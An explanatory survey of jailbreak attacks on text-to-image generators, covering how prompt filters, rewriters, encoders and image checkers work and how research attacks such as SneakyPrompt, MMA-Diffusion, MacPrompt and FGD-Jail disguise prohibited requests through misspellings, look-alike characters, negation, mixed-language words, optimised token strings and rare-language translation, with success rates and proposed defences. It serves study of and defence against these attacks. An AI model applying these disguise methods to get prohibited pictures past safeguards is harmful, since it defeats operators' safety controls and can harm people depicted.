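# Jailbreaking text-to-image models with disguised requests: methods, success rates and defences

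## How image generators and their safeguards work

A text-to-image system turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, Midjourney, and the image tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Companies that offer these systems prohibit some pictures, such as sexual images of real people or instructions for making weapons, and add safeguards that block requests for them. A jailbreak is a request that gets a prohibited picture anyway. Usually the user disguises the request so that the safeguards don't detect the harm in it, but the part of the system that draws the picture still acts on it.

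### From prompt to picture

In a typical system, a harmless request, such as one for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, first goes through a prompt filter. A language model often then rewrites it. A text encoder converts the text into a form the generator can use, and an image checker examines the image the generator produces.

The prompt filter checks the request before image generation starts, and either blocks it or lets it through. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. A text classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, can catch harmful prompts that contain no listed word. Some services instead use a large language model, which can consider the meaning of the whole sentence. Prompt filters are a common first barrier because they need few resources and are convenient (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026, *Mind the Gap*).

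Prompt rewriting is mainly meant to improve the picture. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page for the company's hosted version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 (retired in March 2026), gives an example in which a language model turns a six-word prompt for a skyline into four sentences with a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Microsoft's service rewrote the prompt before filtering it, and customers could not switch the rewriting off. Rewriting also had a safety purpose. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts and replaced branded objects with generic ones. Rewriting can also make a disguised request fail by changing its carefully chosen wording.

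The generator cannot use words directly, so a text encoder first converts the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. (In practice, each piece of the prompt gets its own vector, but one is enough for this explanation.) The best-known text encoder is part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. The training makes the vector for a picture point in a similar direction to the vector for its caption. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

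Stable Diffusion and many similar systems generate images with a diffusion model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. During training, developers compress a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and add random noise to it in many small steps until only noise remains. A neural network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt. To create a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A decoder then turns the resulting latent into pixels.

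The prompt steers this process at every step. The network makes one prediction with the prompt, ε(z, c, t), and one with an empty prompt, ε(z, ∅, t). The system combines them as follows:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)], with α > 1

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction. With α = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. A larger α amplifies the difference, so the picture follows the prompt more closely.

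This calculation does not depend on whether the picture is allowed. The generator works from c, so two prompts with nearly the same c give similar pictures even if they share no words. Developers can remove unwanted pictures from the training data, or apply concept erasure, which changes a generator so it no longer draws a given concept. Without such measures, the generator draws whatever the encoded prompt describes. The prompt filter typically processes the same words with a different model, so it can miss a meaning that the generator picks up. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy.

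The image checker inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Early checkers compared the picture's CLIP vector with a short list of stored vectors. OpenAI now uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a separate language-model check runs first, and then the vision-language model examines everything that goes into the image tool and the picture that comes out.

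Many newer systems build image generation into a multimodal language model, which handles pictures as well as text, instead of using a separate CLIP-style text encoder. OpenAI made this change in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the new generator, which is autoregressive. An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single autoregressive model with more than 80 billion parameters that both interprets and generates pictures. Other systems are hybrids. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), an autoregressive model first produces a coarse code for the picture and a diffusion model helps render it, while Alibaba's *Wan-Image* (2026) joins a large language model to a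 diffusion model.

A chat model can recognise a harmful request and refuse to start the image tool, and OpenAI counts such refusals as its first line of defence. But the new generators also accept pictures as input, follow detailed instructions and draw legible text, which gives users more places to put a harmful request.

### The three conditions of a jailbreak

Li and colleagues write the whole system as a formula. Let F be the prompt filter, G the generator together with its text encoder, and H the image checker. F and H give 1 when they reject something and 0 when they accept it. For a prompt x, the system T returns

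T(x) = G(x), if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 0
T(x) = no picture, otherwise

The formula says when a user gets a picture. A jailbreak also needs the picture to be the prohibited one, so a disguised prompt x′ must meet three conditions at once:

1. It passes the prompt filter: F(x′) = 0.
2. The picture G(x′) still shows the prohibited content.
3. The picture passes the image checker: H(G(x′)) = 0.

If the service rewrites prompts, the generator receives the rewritten version, and the content has to survive that step too.

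These conditions conflict. A blander prompt is more likely to pass the filter but less likely to produce prohibited content. A more explicit picture is more clearly prohibited content, but the checker can catch it more easily. Li and colleagues saw the first conflict when they tried several attacks on OpenAI's GPT-image-2. Prompts from an older method, MMA-Diffusion, produced a picture every time, a bypass rate of 100%. But with one picture per prompt, one of the two automatic judges found no violations, and the other found them in about 13% of cases. The attack success rate, which counts only attempts that also produce prohibited content, was therefore far below the bypass rate.

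Not every experiment tests all three conditions. The six laboratory systems in the same paper had a prompt filter and a generator but no image checker, so an attack on them had to get past one fewer safeguard than an attack on a typical commercial service.

For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts it had designed to produce violations. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the pictures (22%) broke the rules. The prompt safeguard caught 529 of those 685 and the image safeguard caught 598. Only 27 got past both, which is just under 1% of all attempts. If the two safeguards' misses were unrelated, about 20 would be expected to get through. This suggests that the safeguards are slightly prone to missing the same pictures, though the difference is small. Someone who keeps adjusting a request after each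 refusal might well get past them more often than OpenAI's own prompts did.

### What the attacker has access to

How easily an attacker can find a prompt that meets the conditions depends on access to the target. Researchers distinguish three levels.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate how a small change in the prompt would affect the output, and improve the prompt systematically instead of by guesswork. Openly released models such as Stable Diffusion allow this, and most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were based on Stable Diffusion. Users of closed commercial services rarely have such access.

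In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the service returns, either a picture or a refusal. The attacker sends a prompt, looks at the result, changes the prompt and tries again. This can be effective, but each attempt costs money, and the operator may notice a long series of near-identical requests.

In a zero-query attack, the attacker develops the prompt without contacting the target, for instance by using public filters and encoders as stand-ins, and sends only the finished version. The operator sees no earlier attempts, but the attacker gets no feedback from the target while writing the prompt. The method relies on the target making the same mistakes as the stand-ins. Li and colleagues found that prompts tuned against one type of filter often failed against another.

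### What researchers test, and why

The usual test categories are nudity and sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. Some studies add political content or deceptive pictures of real people. Much of the research focuses mainly on nudity, which accounts for 120 of the 150 prompts in Li and colleagues' experiments, for example.

Results for nudity are a poor guide to the other categories. In OpenAI's tests of one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 11.9% of the hate prompts, mostly because the system answered the other hate prompts with a harmless picture. Overall, 1.09% of prompts resulted in a prohibited picture being shown, with rates ranging from zero for extremism to 2.86% for the category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

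Services also check different things at different stages. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation lists separate filter codes for prompts and for pictures. Sexual content and violence have codes for both, while "toxic" and "vulgar" content have codes only for prompts.

Images containing harmful instructions are a more recent concern, because they are useful only if the generator can draw readable text and accurate diagrams. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, it prompted the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the pictures and judged that in limited cases they were accurate enough to be of some help. OpenAI then applied an image-specific version of its biological safety policy to all inputs and outputs.

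The main reason for running such attacks, as in computer security, is to find weaknesses before someone exploits them. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) presents its white-box attack as a tool for developers to find problematic prompts in large numbers. OpenAI hires outside testers for the same purpose. For GPT-4o, it turned thousands of their adversarial conversations into automated tests that it could rerun on its safeguards. *ART* (2024) aims instead to protect ordinary users. It searches for harmless prompts that lead to unsafe pictures, a failure that involves no disguise or bad intent.

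### The first checker that researchers took apart

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an undocumented image checker. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the checker's design from its code. The checker computed the CLIP vector of a finished picture and compared it with 17 stored vectors, each of which stood for a sensitive concept. If the cosine similarity with any of them exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black image. The checker also had three "special care" vectors. A picture close to one of these lowered the 17 thresholds, which made the checker stricter.

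The developers had published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a method also used to crack weak passwords. They ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP and looked for matching vectors, which gave them 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The checker did not test for violence or gore, so a violent picture met the third condition without any disguise. The special care concepts all described children, but they only tightened the check for sexual content, so violent pictures of children passed too.

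The checker was unreliable even for sexual content. A single vector represented the entire picture, so the explicit part of a scene with many unrelated details had little influence on the result. The checker also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden.

The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues agreed this was a valid reason but thought the drawbacks of hiding them were greater, because people who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not know what the checker left out.

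### Where a disguise can sit

Later attacks faced better safeguards and hid the prohibited meaning in different ways. Some alter the words, using changed spellings or computer-optimised strings that look like nonsense to a person but that the text encoder places close to a prohibited concept. Others use ordinary language to describe what the picture should look like without naming what it shows. OpenAI's testers encountered this in early versions of DALL·E 3, and the company called the harmless substitutes "visual synonyms". A user can also split a request into parts, or spread it over several turns of a conversation, so that each part is harmless when the filter examines it alone. Harmful content can also appear in an image the user uploads or in text the generator draws inside its output, where a filter that examines only the written prompt may miss it.

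## Why image generators can be easier to deceive than text models

A harmful request that fails with a chatbot can succeed with an image generator. Researchers have proposed four reasons: a picture has more possible descriptions than a filter can list, the prompt filter and the generator interpret the same prompt differently, a plain generator is not trained to refuse, and safety training on text may not carry over to pictures. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Image services have a partly offsetting advantage, because they can inspect a finished picture before the user sees it.

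### Many descriptions of one picture

A user can get a picture of a zebra by typing "zebra", describing a small horse with black and white stripes, or using the word for zebra in another language. Any of these can work if the text encoder gives it a representation close enough to that of a zebra. A filter that searches for the English word catches only the first request.

While preparing their attack, Li and colleagues collected 646 pairs, each with a sensitive term and a softer paraphrase, and graded them from 0 to 4. A pair scored well if a language-model filter responded mildly to the paraphrase and CLIP still placed it near the original term. The researchers considered a score of 2 or more usable, and 412 pairs (64%) reached it. They had chosen paraphrases that were already close in meaning, so an arbitrary rewording would probably do worse.

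A request for a picture can reveal less about its aim than a request for instructions. A user can list shapes, colours and positions without saying what they depict together, whereas a user who wants instructions from a chatbot has to convey what they should achieve, or the chatbot cannot write them. This matters more than the number of ways to word a harmful request, since harmful questions to chatbots can also be worded in many ways.

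The problem is most serious for filters that use word lists. A language model that evaluates the whole sentence does not need a list of every wording, but one such filter still let through about half of the prompts from Li and colleagues' FGD-Jail attack.

### Two readings of the same prompt

FGD-Jail takes its name from the filter-generator discrepancy, which Li and colleagues define formally. Let c be a visual concept, such as nudity, in the original prompt x, and let x′ be the disguised version. Let A(x, c) stand for how recognisable the concept is in the prompt, with a subscript F for the filter and G for the generator. An ideal disguise satisfies two conditions:

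A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c)

A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

Disguising the prompt makes the concept much harder for the filter to recognise but leaves it about as recognisable to the generator. Nobody can measure this recognisability directly, so the researchers estimated it using the responses of publicly available filters and, for the generator, the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the original and disguised prompts. The estimate for the generator is weaker because the generator still has to turn the encoded prompt into a picture over many steps, and the researchers acknowledge that no score based on text alone captures this faithfully.

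They trace the discrepancy to two sources, one in how models split up words and one in how they interpret sentences.

Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into short pieces called tokens. Some filters are built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, and if a word contains an unfamiliar character, it can replace the entire word with a marker that means "unknown", so the filter never receives the word. CLIP's tokeniser can always fall back on individual bytes, so parts of the word survive.

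To test this explanation, Li and colleagues took three sexual or vulgar words and replaced one letter with each of 31 look-alike characters. Twenty of the characters made the BERT tokeniser produce the "unknown" marker and 11 did not. They put the altered words into ten prompts and ran a BERT-type classifier on them. The verdict changed from unsafe to safe in 63.3% of cases when the marker appeared, compared with 6.4% when it did not. Since both sets of characters look similar to a person, most of the effect seems to come from the tokeniser rather than the misspelling itself. The effect was strongest for the shortest word (90%) and weakest for the longest (40%). This is good evidence about one kind of filter, but the researchers tested only three words and did not generate any images.

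### Negation and word order

CLIP captures which words a prompt contains much better than how they relate to one another. Researchers compare this to a bag of words, because the order is lost. CLIP produces similar vectors for "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", and for the same prompt with and without the word "not". A language-model filter usually interprets "not" correctly as a request to leave something out, but the generator may draw it anyway.

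Li and colleagues tested whether adding a negation gets sensitive words past Qwen3Guard, a language-model filter from Alibaba. Of 2,856 cases in which the filter blocked a sensitive word on its own, 74.2% passed after the researchers added a negation. However, Qwen3Guard sorts text into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the researchers counted only "unsafe" as blocked. A service that also blocked controversial prompts would have stopped some of these cases. Combining the negation with altered letters in the sensitive word was less effective, with 51.2% of cases passing.

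Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, found a mismatch between the language model and the image generator in OpenAI's commercial product DALL·E 3. The language model rewrote prompts and normally removed the names of public figures. But if a user asked for a politician who was *not* a particular person, it could leave the name in because the request broke no rule. The name then reached the generator, which tended to ignore the "not".

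They give little evidence of how well this works. They published two example pictures that contradicted the literal prompt, but no success rate. They also calculated that the CLIP vectors of a prompt with and without "not" had a cosine similarity of 95.64%. This is limited evidence because two prompts that share nearly all their words would probably have similar vectors anyway, and the calculation used an openly available CLIP model, not the encoder inside DALL·E 3.

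Larger studies with harmless prompts confirm that generators handle negation badly. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generator configurations on pairs such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for positive statements to 31.3% for negated ones, but accuracy on whether two objects were near each other barely changed (45.8% and 43.2%). For 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

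*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly a concept appeared when the prompt asked for it and when the prompt excluded it. On the paper's scale, 1 means negation worked perfectly and 0 means it made no difference. Three downloadable generators scored 0.038 or less, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because many concepts appeared too weakly for the automatic measurement even when the prompt asked for them. The concept was clearly present under both prompts in 8–19% of cases.

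CLIP is probably one of several causes, but it is less clear how much it contributes. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, and accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model that fails most of the benchmark, which makes the benefit of a better encoder hard to detect. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that removing the negated concept from the CLIP vector improved accuracy by up to 37% over the alternatives on 107 negated prompts. But that experiment used GALIP, a different kind of generator that receives a single vector for the whole prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion receives one for each token.

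### How response times exposed DALL·E's filters

The negation trick was part of a broader investigation. OpenAI had not published the details of DALL·E's safeguards, so Villa and colleagues inferred them from response times. Checking a prompt against a word list takes a fraction of a second, but an image checker can't reject a picture until the generator has made it. The delay before a refusal therefore shows roughly how far the request got.

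For DALL·E 2, the researchers chose 25 words that the system always refused, including the names of political leaders, and compared each with a slightly misspelled version. DALL·E 2 refused the correctly spelled words within 0.25 seconds and always took longer than that to refuse the misspelled ones. The researchers concluded that a word list caught the original words and a slower filter, perhaps one that compared CLIP vectors, caught the misspelled ones.

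DALL·E 3 took longer than DALL·E 2 to refuse prompts. Its fastest refusal came after 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The delay would make sense if a language model rewrote each prompt before any filter examined it, which is the order Microsoft's documentation describes for its hosted version. Most DALL·E 3 refusals came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most successful pictures, probably because an image checker rejected finished pictures.

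ChatGPT sent internal messages to the user's browser that the page did not display, and the researchers used them to see when the rewriting ended and the drawing began. Rewriting nearly always took less than 4.8 seconds, and drawing nearly always took more. Refusals that mentioned the content policy tended to appear early enough to have come from a text filter. A vaguer error message appeared only after 4.8 seconds, when a picture probably already existed. The researchers reported the leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it in October 2024.

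Villa and colleagues also gave 84 prompts to both systems. Both accepted 47 and both refused 18. Of the other 19, DALL·E 2 alone accepted 11 and DALL·E 3 alone accepted 8, so the newer system was not simply a stricter version of the older one. Some of these differences may be chance, since DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted it unchanged on another attempt. In a second test, the researchers took 100 of the most problematic prompts that DALL·E 3 had rewritten and drawn, and submitted them to DALL·E 2, which refused 23.

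In the largest experiment, the researchers translated 42 harmful English prompts into 26 other languages and combined each version, including the English, with three different introductory instructions, giving 3,402 requests. By their published counts, DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the 126 English requests (26%) and 1,717 of the 3,276 in other languages (52%). These rates only measure whether the model accepted a request, but an automatic classifier also found more harmful pictures for some languages with little text online. Yiddish produced more than 2.3 times as many as English, and Maori more than 1.4 times as many. Results differed widely between languages, and some rare ones gave no advantage.

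The researchers attribute the language effect to safety training being mostly in English. Chatbots have the same weakness, and earlier work had already used rare languages to jailbreak them. In this case, the image system's weakness came from the language model inside it.

The timing differences could help an attacker, because a later refusal means a prompt has passed more safeguards. Villa and colleagues proposed delaying refusals so that they take as long as successful requests, and showed that the necessary delays follow a pattern a service could imitate. They also suggested translating prompts into English before filtering and using the same filters across all of a company's products. They did not test whether any of these proposals would stop the attacks.

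### Generators without refusal training

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a chatbot can still decline a request that its filter has missed. A plain diffusion generator has no such training, so only the filters around it can block a harmful request.

Putting a language model in front of the generator helps because it can tone down requests that it doesn't refuse. Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to score the English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, before and after the language model rewrote them. Rewriting reduced the harmfulness scores by 64% on average, with a median reduction of 84%.

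Newer models that produce both text and pictures could in principle refuse an image request as a chatbot does. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two commercial models do. Most of GPT-5's refusals of harmful text requests came from the model itself, in words. When GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 was asked for harmful pictures, every refusal came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. This result may depend on how a user accesses the model, since ChatGPT's chat model can refuse image requests itself.

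### Whether safety training carries over from text to pictures

*TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between text and pictures, in a pilot for an attack called TYPO. The researchers sent 400 harmful requests in eight categories from AdvBench, a standard collection, to a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. They sent each request twice, asking once for an answer in text and once for an image of text. The model complied more often with the image version in all eight categories, by an average of 43.8 percentage points.

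This is a large gap, but the pilot covered one model, with one attempt per version. The pictures contained only text, so it provides no evidence about violent or sexual scenes. The two versions were also not quite equivalent. The image prompt asked for a picture containing the words of the harmful request, so a model might count as compliant for merely copying the user's sentence onto a blank page, which is considerably less harmful than a chatbot answering the request.

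A stricter test in the same paper gave much lower figures. Xie and colleagues sent undisguised requests to four commercial image models and used GPT-5 as the judge, counting only pictures that it scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmful content. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 produced no such pictures for either of two sets of requests. The other three models, including Google's Nano Banana Pro, had success rates of 9% to 34%. TYPO's disguised requests had success rates of over 90%, but that reflects the disguise as well as the change from text to pictures.

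Lee and colleagues provide broader evidence that pictures are less well protected. Twelve of the models they tested could produce either text or a picture from a written request, and attacks on eleven of these succeeded more often for pictures than for text. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Model | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
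| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

The gap varies widely between models and is almost absent for Nexus-GEN. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers used different harmful targets for pictures and for text, so some of the gap may come from the requests. For Gemini, they tested 2.5 Flash Image for pictures but 2.5 Pro for text.

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), another benchmark, gives a more mixed result. It reports a safety rate of 63.59% for harmful text-to-image requests, well above the 38.55% for another of its tasks. But a high safety rate can be misleading. The model did best on privacy, which the paper says could be because it cannot draw recognisable people.

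Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich found in *Modal Aphasia* that models can draw things they cannot describe accurately, which suggests why safety training might fail to carry over from text to images. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and to describe them separately in words. About 6% of the checked details were wrong in the pictures, compared with about 45% in the descriptions. The researchers then trained two smaller models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories but did little better than guessing when asked about these features in words.

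To test how this affects safety, Aerni and colleagues used feet as a harmless stand-in for a prohibited subject. They first trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when a prompt contained an obscure phrase. Then they trained it, using text alone, to refuse requests for feet, including misspelled ones. The model refused 89% of requests using ordinary words but only 24% of those using the obscure phrase. It could also still draw feet when the software skipped the stage at which it might refuse and went straight to drawing, which is how Janus-Pro normally generates images.

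The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse requests for a subject and still be able to draw it. It does not show how common this is in commercial systems, because the researchers planted the phrase themselves and left it out of the refusal training. Results also varied considerably between training runs. A text-only model might also miss a code word left out of its refusal training.

Models that take images as input but answer in text show a similar gap when the harmful content is in the input, though this is only indirect evidence about image generators. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three models written safety guidance, then presented harmful instructions either as text or inside an image. Moving the instructions into an image raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL. *Text2VLM* (2025)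 likewise found fewer refusals when harmful prompts included images, especially for medical requests, although on its other test sets the models were poor at refusing even plain-text prompts.

Together, the studies make it likely that safety training carries over only partly from text requests to image requests. But none of them isolates the effect of asking for a picture, which would require comparing the two kinds of request with the same model, the same harmful content and a strict judge.

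### Checking the finished picture

A disguise that gets a request past the prompt filter may not hide anything in the picture. If the user wanted nudity, the picture has to show nudity, and the image checker receives the same pixels as the user. Chatbot services can screen their answers too, but a text answer can stay in code or a rare language and still be useful to the person who asked for it, whereas most prohibited pictures have to be recognisable at a glance.

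This helps to explain why the MMA-Diffusion prompts always got a picture from GPT-image-2 but seldom a prohibited one. FGD-Jail did better in the same tests by Li and colleagues. With one picture generated per prompt, its attack success rate was 22% under either judge, though stricter judging can lower such figures. In OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image safeguard caught more of the violations than the prompt safeguard did, which also shows the value of inspecting images.

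Checkers can also read text inside pictures. Xie and colleagues tested text-recognition software combined with a language-model filter on harmful pictures from GPT-Image-2. Only 9% of the pictures with plainly laid-out text got past it, but those with unusual layouts got through much more often.

Inspection works better with some models than others. When Lee and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own output was unsafe, many leading models agreed with outside judges only about 60% of the time. Anyone who runs a downloaded generator at home can also switch the checker off.

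## Altered words and optimised token strings

Misspellings, invented words and strings of word fragments chosen by an algorithm can hide a sensitive word from a filter without changing what the generator draws. They can work because the text encoder accepts any text, even nonsense. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which adding five random characters to a harmless prompt changed the picture considerably.

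Attackers want to control that effect. If E is the text encoder, F the prompt filter and x the original prompt, they look for a disguised prompt x′ that the encoder places close to the original and the filter accepts:

maximise cos(E(x′), E(x)), subject to F(x′) = 0

Trying every string is infeasible because CLIP's vocabulary of nearly 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁶ strings of ten tokens. Attacks differ mainly in how they search and in what they use in place of E and F when they have no access to the target's own.

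### Made-up words

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) showed that generators can draw recognisable things from words that don't exist. In one example, DALL·E 2 drew birds when given a nonsense word made from pieces of the words for "birds" in several European languages. The paper calls this macaronic prompting, after an old term for text that mixes languages.

The trick works because the model has learned to associate pieces of words, as well as whole words, with pictures. Only some of the paper's invented words worked in more than one generator. Finding a word that works takes trial and error, which later researchers automated.

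### SneakyPrompt's search by trial and error

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) was the first automated attack on the safeguards of image generators. It replaces the sensitive words in a prompt with made-up ones and leaves the rest unchanged. It searches for these replacements using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its next choice.

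A local copy of CLIP encodes the original prompt. A small neural network assembles a replacement word from pieces in CLIP's vocabulary, and the program sends the altered prompt to the target service. If the service returns a picture, the reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for that picture and its vector for the original prompt. If it refuses, the reward is negative, and the penalty grows as the search goes on. The network adjusts and tries again until a picture is similar enough or the search reaches its limit. After several refusals in a row, the program starts replacing another word as well.

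SneakyPrompt therefore tests the constraint F(x′) = 0 on the real filter. Against DALL·E 2 it succeeded for 57.15% of prompts, with an average of about 24 queries. Against Stable Diffusion with six safeguards, tested one at a time, its average success rate was 96.37%. A word list was the easiest to get past (100%, after about two queries) and a text classifier the hardest (78.84%, after about 20). SneakyPrompt needed fewer than ten queries on average to get past Stable Diffusion's original image checker, whereas a brute-force search needed more than 1,000.

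The paper calls these figures bypass rates, but they are closer to attack success rates because the picture also had to keep the prohibited content. The paper's definition divides by the total number of queries, but a filter that took nine queries per prompt to bypass could not then have a rate of 100%. The researchers presumably divided by the number of original prompts.

When they resubmitted the successful prompts, only about 70% got past Stable Diffusion's image checkers again, because the generator produces a different image each time. Prompts that had passed a text filter or DALL·E 2's safeguards passed every time. This suggests that DALL·E 2 was mostly filtering text, which fits the response times that Villa and colleagues later measured.

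SneakyPrompt did less well in later tests. *GenBreak* (2025) found that it performed poorly against generators with integrated filters. When Li and colleagues sent SneakyPrompt's prompts to GPT-image-2, 82% produced a picture, but with one picture per prompt only 4% or 9% produced a violation, depending on the judge. They had run the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the attack had no feedback from GPT-image-2 and the test only shows how well its prompts transfer.

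Yang, Hui and colleagues suggested blocking prompts that contain words found in no dictionary as a simple defence. They knew of no filter that did this at the time, and expected that a future attack could get around this defence by searching only among real words.

### MMA-Diffusion's calculated strings

SneakyPrompt needs a response from the service to learn whether a change helped. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calculates this in advance. Its text attack uses the public text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to directly maximise the cosine similarity in the formula above.

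The attack starts from random letters. For each position in the string, it computes a gradient, which estimates how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the similarity at that position. It then builds candidate strings from the most promising tokens, keeps the best one and repeats. It uses a list of sensitive words in place of a real filter and never picks a token from that list. The result is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and a few whole words.

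The researchers tested the attack with 1,000 sexual captions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it succeeded 67.5% of the time with one picture per prompt and 83.4% with four, averaged over three automatic judges. These figures show that a jumbled string can preserve the meaning of a prompt. They are much weaker evidence of whether it can get past filters, because the only prompt filter tested was a word list. According to the supplement to *MMA-Diffusion* (2024), it was the same list that the attack had avoided.

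The researchers also tested the attack on two commercial services with unknown filters. They wrote ten disguised versions of each of 30 prompts and counted the attack as successful if at least one version worked, as judged by people. It succeeded for 83.33% of the prompts on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai.

The rates for individual versions were much lower. On Midjourney, 22% of the disguised sexual prompts passed the filter and 18% of those produced a sexual picture, so 3.96% succeeded overall. The overall success rate was 27.67% for bloody pictures and 41.11% for horror. The published figures imply a rate of about 32% across all 300 disguised prompts. The headline figure of 83.33% therefore fairly describes what a persistent user could achieve in late 2023, but not how often a disguised prompt worked.

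Prompts about famous people often failed for a different reason. The attack had to avoid their names, and the closest string it could find sometimes described someone associated with the person instead. Attempts to get a picture of Joe Biden often produced pictures of Barack Obama.

### Words mixed from several languages

*MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates macaronic prompting. The program translates a sensitive word into dozens of languages and keeps the translations that produce the intended kind of picture. It then cuts these translations into pieces, which need not match a tokeniser's, and joins them into a new word. An image classifier scores the pictures this word produces, and the program changes the cuts and the order of the pieces to raise the score. The attack needs pictures from a generator but no access to its parameters.

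In tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the mixed words always got past a word list. Latent Guard, a filter that compares the encoded prompt with prohibited concepts, let through 82% of the sexual prompts and 80% of the violent ones. A BERT-based classifier let through 70% of the sexual prompts and 98% of the violent ones. The researchers did not test a language-model filter. Without a concept-erasure defence on the generator, 56% of the sexual prompts and 42% of the violent ones produced prohibited content with one picture per prompt. With five pictures per prompt, these rates rose to 96% and 72%.

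The researchers also report success rates of 65% on DALL·E 3 and 96% on Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the researchers don't say in the main text how many pictures each attempt allowed.

MacPrompt's results show a weakness in the formula at the start. The researchers compared the CLIP vector of each disguised prompt with those of the original prompt and a harmless one. In all six categories tested, including dogs and cars, the disguised prompt was on average slightly closer to the harmless one, yet it produced pictures resembling those from the original. A likely reason is that Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token, so a few tokens can determine the subject even if the prompt as a whole looks harmless. Similarity between whole prompts is easy to calculate, but it gives attackers and filters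 only a rough guide to what the generator will draw.

### FGD-Jail, an attack without contact with the target

The FGD-Jail attack that Li and colleagues published in August 2026 combines altered characters with softer wording and negation. In place of the target's filter, the search uses two public ones, a classifier and a language model, and takes the higher of their risk scores:

R(x′) = max(R_classifier(x′), R_language-model(x′))

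A prompt counts as low-risk only if both filters rate it so. The search keeps a population of disguised prompts, selects those with the best scores, and recombines and alters them to make the next generation. At first the score rewards both low risk and similarity to the original. Once the risk is below a set limit, the score stops rewarding further reductions and mainly rewards preserving the meaning. In a pilot, a stricter limit led to prompts that the researchers call "safe but semantically hollow", which passed the filter but no longer produced the intended picture.

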